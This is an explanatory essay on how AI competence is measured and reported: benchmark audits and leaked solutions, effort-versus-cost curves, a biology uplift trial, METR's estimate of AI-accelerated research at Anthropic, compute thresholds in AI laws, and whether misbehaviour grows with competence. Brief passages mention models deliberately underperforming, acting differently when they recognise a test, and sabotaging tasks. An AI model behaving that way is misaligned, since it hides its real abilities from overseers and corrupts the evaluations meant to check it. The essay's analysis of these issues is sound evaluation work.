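Scoring errors can make a result too high or too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems. The company's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked.

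That share applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had selected because models struggled with them. But it means about 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs might therefore score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

Some models had seen the original repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of them, and Gemini needed only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case it mentioned the software's release notes in its written reasoning, and those notes contained the detail that the hidden test required. On such problems, a model that remembers the answer can outscore a more skilful one that doesn't.

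OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate means about 587 passes, but even the lower of the audit's two counts of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 passes must have been on broken tasks. In those cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or the tests may have accepted incomplete work. Engineers considered tests that accept incomplete work the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

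Both benchmarks took their tasks from the records of real software projects, whose tests check one particular change and were not designed to evaluate models. OpenAI now recommends using tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. AI systems can also help find faulty tasks, although in this audit the human reviewers marked more tasks as broken than the AI-assisted reviewers did.

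### Prompts, tools and practice

A score can also understate competence because of how testers set up the system. Strict answer formats are one cause, and a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed demand a structured format. A missing tool is another, as when a model without a calculator plans a solution correctly but multiplies incorrectly.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured how much better a model does once it is familiar with the test. They first trained the model on one example with a known answer, which taught it the format. Then, without using an answer key, they let it answer each test question many times and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often.

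Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but over many attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. Training the model on its most common answer teaches it to give that answer on the first attempt. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same training makes the model worse on that question, so the method mostly makes existing ability more reliable.

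Wang and Heckel applied the same treatment to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions that other developers had trained further for reasoning. The reported scores of these versions were on average 27 percentage points above the base model's, but the gap almost disappeared after the treatment. A version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept a consistent lead, which suggests that it had learned something new from R1. On a test of clinical decisions, base models that had done badly at first reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the treatment.

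Training on the test questions could itself inflate the score, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well. The results cover fairly small open models, but they show that a base model's first score can be a poor guide to what it can do.

### Effort and cost

The effort setting is another source of variation. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured these scores and average costs per task on its Intelligence Index:

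| System | Effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 58 | $10.04 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points for about ten times the cost. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model in the same family, scored one point more at maximum effort than Claude Opus 5.5 did at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points if cost doesn't matter, but on a budget of little more than a dollar per task, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 20 points higher.

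For this reason, competence is better reported as a curve of score against spending. A company with a fixed budget can compare systems' scores at that budget. A researcher who wants to know the most a system can do can look at the top end of its curve and check whether it is still rising. The two published points for Claude Opus 5.5 don't show this, because they would fit a curve that flattened out at $5 as well as one that was still rising at $10.

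The cost of an answer is a condition of the test, like the time allowed in an exam, whereas training compute describes how a developer made the model. Using cost in this way therefore doesn't bring back the scale indicators. Prices change for commercial reasons, and a price cut moves the whole curve to the left without changing its height, so a report should also give the number of tokens, which a price change doesn't affect.

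### What success and failure show

If the scoring is sound, repeated success on hard problems that a system has not seen before is good evidence of competence, though a single success may be luck. A failure does not establish that the system lacks the competence, because the prompt may have been unclear, the test may have rejected a correct answer, or the system may have needed a tool or a larger budget. A model might also underperform deliberately, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

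An honest score is closer to a lower bound on competence than to an estimate of it. Repeated failures can still be evidence of inability if testers vary the conditions that might have caused them. If a system fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 14%, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. A thousand more failures with the same poor prompt would lower that figure but wouldn't show how the system performs with a better prompt. Twenty failures across several good prompts, with full tools and the highest effort setting, would be stronger evidence of inability.

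The word "honest" matters because every cause of inflated scores, from leaked items to lax tests, produces successes that don't show competence. Testers have to rule out those causes before claiming that a system can do something. Claiming that it can't is harder, because they have to rule out weak elicitation, and nobody can list every prompt and tool that might have helped.

### Competence and its effects in the world

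A competent system doesn't necessarily make its users more competent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading language models without their usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

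Language models had outperformed experts on written tests of this kind of biology. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with access to them (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without (p = 0.059). People with access also tended to get further in the tasks they didn't finish.

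The models may still have had an effect, despite the small difference. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks gives a best estimate of 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit or none, but make a very large one unlikely for these people and models.

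Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why good test scores didn't lead to more success in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions and use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the participants with access to the models never showed one a picture of their work. Some of the work also takes manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In one task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, so part of the gap between test scores and laboratory success came from the models' own lack of competence.

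The trial tested people working with models, while a benchmark tests the model alone, so neither result can substitute for the other. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer models or more practised users could change the outcome. Finding out whether a system will help novices requires testing novices. Similarly, anyone who wants to hand over real research to a system needs to see results on real research as well as on timed test tasks.

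### What a report of competence should state

Readers can judge a claim of competence only if the report gives them enough detail. It should state:

- the ability, the range of tasks that the claim covers, and the reasons for thinking that the test measures that ability;
- the version of the model, with its prompt, tools, surrounding software and limits on time or length;
- the scores at several effort settings, with the cost and number of tokens for each;
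- the number of items and attempts, and the resulting uncertainty;
- whether the items are public, and how the testers looked for leaks;
- who or what marked the answers, and how many items turned out to be faulty;
- how many versions or set-ups the testers tried, including those with worse results.

Artificial Analysis publishes much of this for its index. For its test of long office projects, it gives the full prompts, states that it allows up to 500 steps without internet access, and names the models that judge the work. Readers also need to know that it runs each of these tasks only once.

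For the physics test, a sound statement would be that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61% of 40 private research-level questions at maximum effort with an offline Python environment, averaged over five attempts per question, with a standard error of up to 8 points. It should also mention that these are only the harder questions from a 70-question test, because otherwise readers would underestimate the model's overall performance.

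## Using competence measures in place of date and compute

Researchers who measure competence separately can compare it with release date and training compute instead of using them as proxies for it. The benefits and limits of this approach are clearest in work on how fast AI is progressing, which models a law should cover, and whether more competent models misbehave more.

### The speed of progress at Anthropic

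From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

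The team measured competence with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is more cautious overall. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

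A model's score on such an index doesn't depend on when the model came out, unlike a score on the Policy Lab's four-ability index. This makes a trend in the scores more convincing. Calculating the trend still requires a date for every model, because speed is the gain in points divided by time.

Unreleased models are hard to date because they have no release date. METR's data included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that adding new unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

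The choice of date for unreleased models can change the slope. Suppose a developer always releases a model three months after training ends. A chart dates its first model by its release in October 2025 and its last, still unreleased, by the end of its training in October 2026. On the chart, the gain took 12 months, but the first model finished training in July 2025, so it actually took 15. The chart would overstate the speed of progress by 25%. Using the end of training for every model avoids this error.

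The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to METR, the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Until we know which explanation is right, the 1.9 is safer as an estimate for Anthropic than for the industry.

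METR also lists reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, including the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### What caused the acceleration

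METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could rule this out only because it had figures for both training compute and competence. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

Part of the evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

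The economics of research suggest another explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI progress:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplied labour by 12 and research compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9. That is more than METR found, which is another reason to doubt the polls. To double the speed of progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5. If the company increased research compute at the same rate as labour, each would only need to double.

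Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do that, since more ideas are of little use without the means to test them. In that case, labour accounts for 55% of the joint effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's direct contribution and 36% for additional research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, so its finding doesn't exclude this explanation.

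The argument has a gap, because the increase in research compute is an inference from what a sensible company would do. If chips were scarce, Anthropic may have added less compute, and AI's share would be larger. The two shares are also compatible. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither, and 80% is the right figure for AI's total influence. A government that wants to know whether limits on research compute would slow progress needs the narrower split between AI and compute.

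Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others a roadmap. The reason is plausible, but the 80% remains a judgement by people who saw the data, with no published calculation behind it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful reading of ambiguous evidence seems less likely.

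This imprecision matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot establish with confidence whether the true value is above or below 2.

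Forecasts also need to account for compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that METR's time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It combines this with a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, and concludes that the horizon's growth depends on the growth of compute. If developers run short of chips or money, extending the old trend in time horizons would give forecasts that are too high. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which fits this conclusion poorly. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew faster, that would reduce the conflict.

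### How far behind a model is, in months

Few people know what a gap of ten index points means, so analysts often convert it back into time:

lag = today's date − the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score.

Sebastian Raschka applied this idea to open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These estimates are compatible because a model can be closer to the leaders in general than in one field, and because the best open models changed between October and December.

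A lag depends on the speed of the leaders as well as on the gap in competence. On the Epoch index, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. A follower 10 points behind would have a lag of

10 / 8.3 × 12 ≈ 14 months

at the earlier rate, but only

10 / 15.5 × 12 ≈ 8 months

at the later one. The lag nearly halves although the follower is exactly as far behind in competence. Conversely, a follower that stays six months behind would have been about 4 points behind at the earlier rate and about 8 points behind at the later one. A headline that open models are "catching up" because their lag has shrunk may therefore describe a gap that has stayed the same or even widened.

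Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several upward-bending curves fit its data about as well as separate straight lines. This uncertainty affects a lag calculated from a fitted trend more than one read directly from the dates of past models.

A lag of three months means that a leading model reached the follower's score three months ago. The follower may take more or less than three months to match today's leader, because its developer may progress more slowly than the leaders did, or faster if it can distil their models. The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower's developer releases a better model.

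How far open models lag also depends on which models count as the frontier. Raschka compared open models with closed ones that the public could use. If a developer has a stronger model that it hasn't released, open models are further behind that one. The lag behind public models is relevant to customers choosing between products, and the lag behind unreleased models is relevant to a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

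### Compute thresholds in three laws

Legislators have mostly chosen compute to decide which models the law should cover:

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can also designate models on the basis of capability or impact |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
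| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |

California and New York include an amount of compute in their definitions of a frontier model. Under the EU AI Act, the criterion is instead whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

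The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it early. Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company expects to use 40% of that capacity. The planned compute is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company can tell before training that the model will exceed the European threshold but not the American ones. An inspector can later check the number of chips, the running time and the electricity bill. With a competence threshold, the company can't tell in advance whether the model will exceed it.

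Compute is also harder to understate than competence. A developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test a model badly, with poor prompts, few tools and a low effort setting. To understate compute, the developer would have to falsify its records.

A model below a compute threshold can match one above it, thanks to distillation, post-training or better methods. Legislators have tried to fix this. Under SB 53, a model's compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. These changes help with particular loopholes, but not with the general problem that reaching a given level of competence takes less and less compute.

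### Thresholds based on capability

The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to consider competence more directly. Under Annex XIII, when the Commission designates a model, it should consider the model's benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, degree of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its parameter count, training data and compute. The list also includes the number of users, which affects how much harm a fault could do but is not a form of competence. The Commission may change the compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops.

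The Act gives no method for combining these criteria and no threshold score. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), from the Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes judging how general and capable a model is from tests in several cognitive domains. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the result as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Another report from the Centre proposes comparing how the model behaves before and after the change, which would also catch modifications that use little compute but have large effects.

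Better tests would not fix one problem with the Act's wording. "High-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, so a model of fixed competence would gradually stop qualifying as those models improve. Yet a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers doesn't become harmless just because a better one has appeared. Defences may improve in the meantime, but a law concerned with harm would do better to name the dangerous ability and the level that causes concern.

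A single general index is a poor basis for a legal threshold. It might rank a model specialised in cyberattacks well below a general assistant that is much worse at them. Uncertainty in the scores would also cause disputes about models near the threshold. If a law had set the limit at 150 on the Epoch index, nobody could have said with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.5 was above it, because the 90% interval for its score ran from 148.0 to 152.7.

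Compute thresholds work best early on, for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results, and competence thresholds work best after that, for deciding what safeguards a particular model needs. SB 53 already does part of this. It applies to developers based on their compute and revenue, and requires them to publish how they will assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities. But developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities themselves, and the law doesn't cover a highly competent model trained with less compute. Letting regulators designate such models, as the European law does, would close that gap.

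A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, so regulators should treat the two differently. Repeated success on well-made tests of a dangerous ability should be enough to bring a model under the law, but a developer who wants an exemption should have to show that the testers used good prompts, full tools and high effort settings. The drawback is that some harmless models would stay regulated longer than necessary.

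### Whether misbehaviour grows with competence

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. One of their central concerns is whether systems become more or less trustworthy as they become more competent. A study of this needs one measure for misbehaviour and a separate one for competence, because many tests mix the two. If misbehaviour counts only when it succeeds, then

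rate of successful misbehaviour = chance of trying × chance of success when trying.

Suppose Model A tries to sabotage a task in 10% of cases and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while Model B tries in only 5% of cases but succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The rate of successful sabotage is then 1% for Model A and 3% for Model B, three times as high even though Model B tries half as often. This rate is useful for estimating damage, but evaluating a training method requires measuring the inclination to sabotage separately from the skill.

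Release date cannot replace a competence measure in studies of misbehavior, because newer models are usually more competent and their developers have also changed the safety training. If newer models misbehave less, either change may be the cause. Researchers can start to separate the two by comparing models with similar competence but different release dates or developers. In these comparisons, the release date roughly indicates which training methods a developer had available.

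In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues took dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and used their first principal component, which explained about three-quarters of the variation, as a general capability score. They then calculated how strongly each of many safety benchmarks correlated with this score.

The correlation was high for several well-known tests, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement (both about 0.8). Among measures of calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of about 0.95, while a measure of calibration error alone had only about 0.2. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of hazardous knowledge, because more capable models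 know more dangerous facts, which lowers their score.

The team worried that a developer could make a larger model, get a higher score on a "safety" benchmark, and present this as progress in safety. They recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This is good advice, because when the correlation is high, a higher score alone is poor evidence that a new safety method worked. A high correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark fails to measure safety, though, since more competent models may really give fewer false answers.

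Subtracting the average score of equally capable models from a model's score leaves the part that its safety training might explain. If a model scores 80 on a truthfulness test and equally capable models average 74, that part is 6 points. The correlations should be retested before they are applied to current models, because they come from models of 2024 and earlier and depend on how widely the models in a sample differ in competence.

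Alexander Hägele and colleagues took up a different part of the problem in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt the same problems repeatedly and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs in the average answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

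error = bias² + variance,

incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average. The team tested leading reasoning models and a family of open models of different sizes on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They also trained small models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure.

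The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often as incoherent as small models, or more so. In the optimisation experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, though averaging is impossible when an action can't be undone.

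Hägele and colleagues see this as a reason to expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports a narrower conclusion, because incoherence is the share of error due to variance and doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but the large model has less of both kinds of error. Even a small share of consistent errors may matter a great deal if those errors are the dangerous ones.

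The comparison by size also uses parameter count in place of competence. This is reasonable within one family, because the developer trained the models in similar ways and differences between developers don't affect the result. It would not work across families, so to extend the finding to all models, researchers would have to place them on a competence scale built from other tasks and plot bias and variance separately against it.
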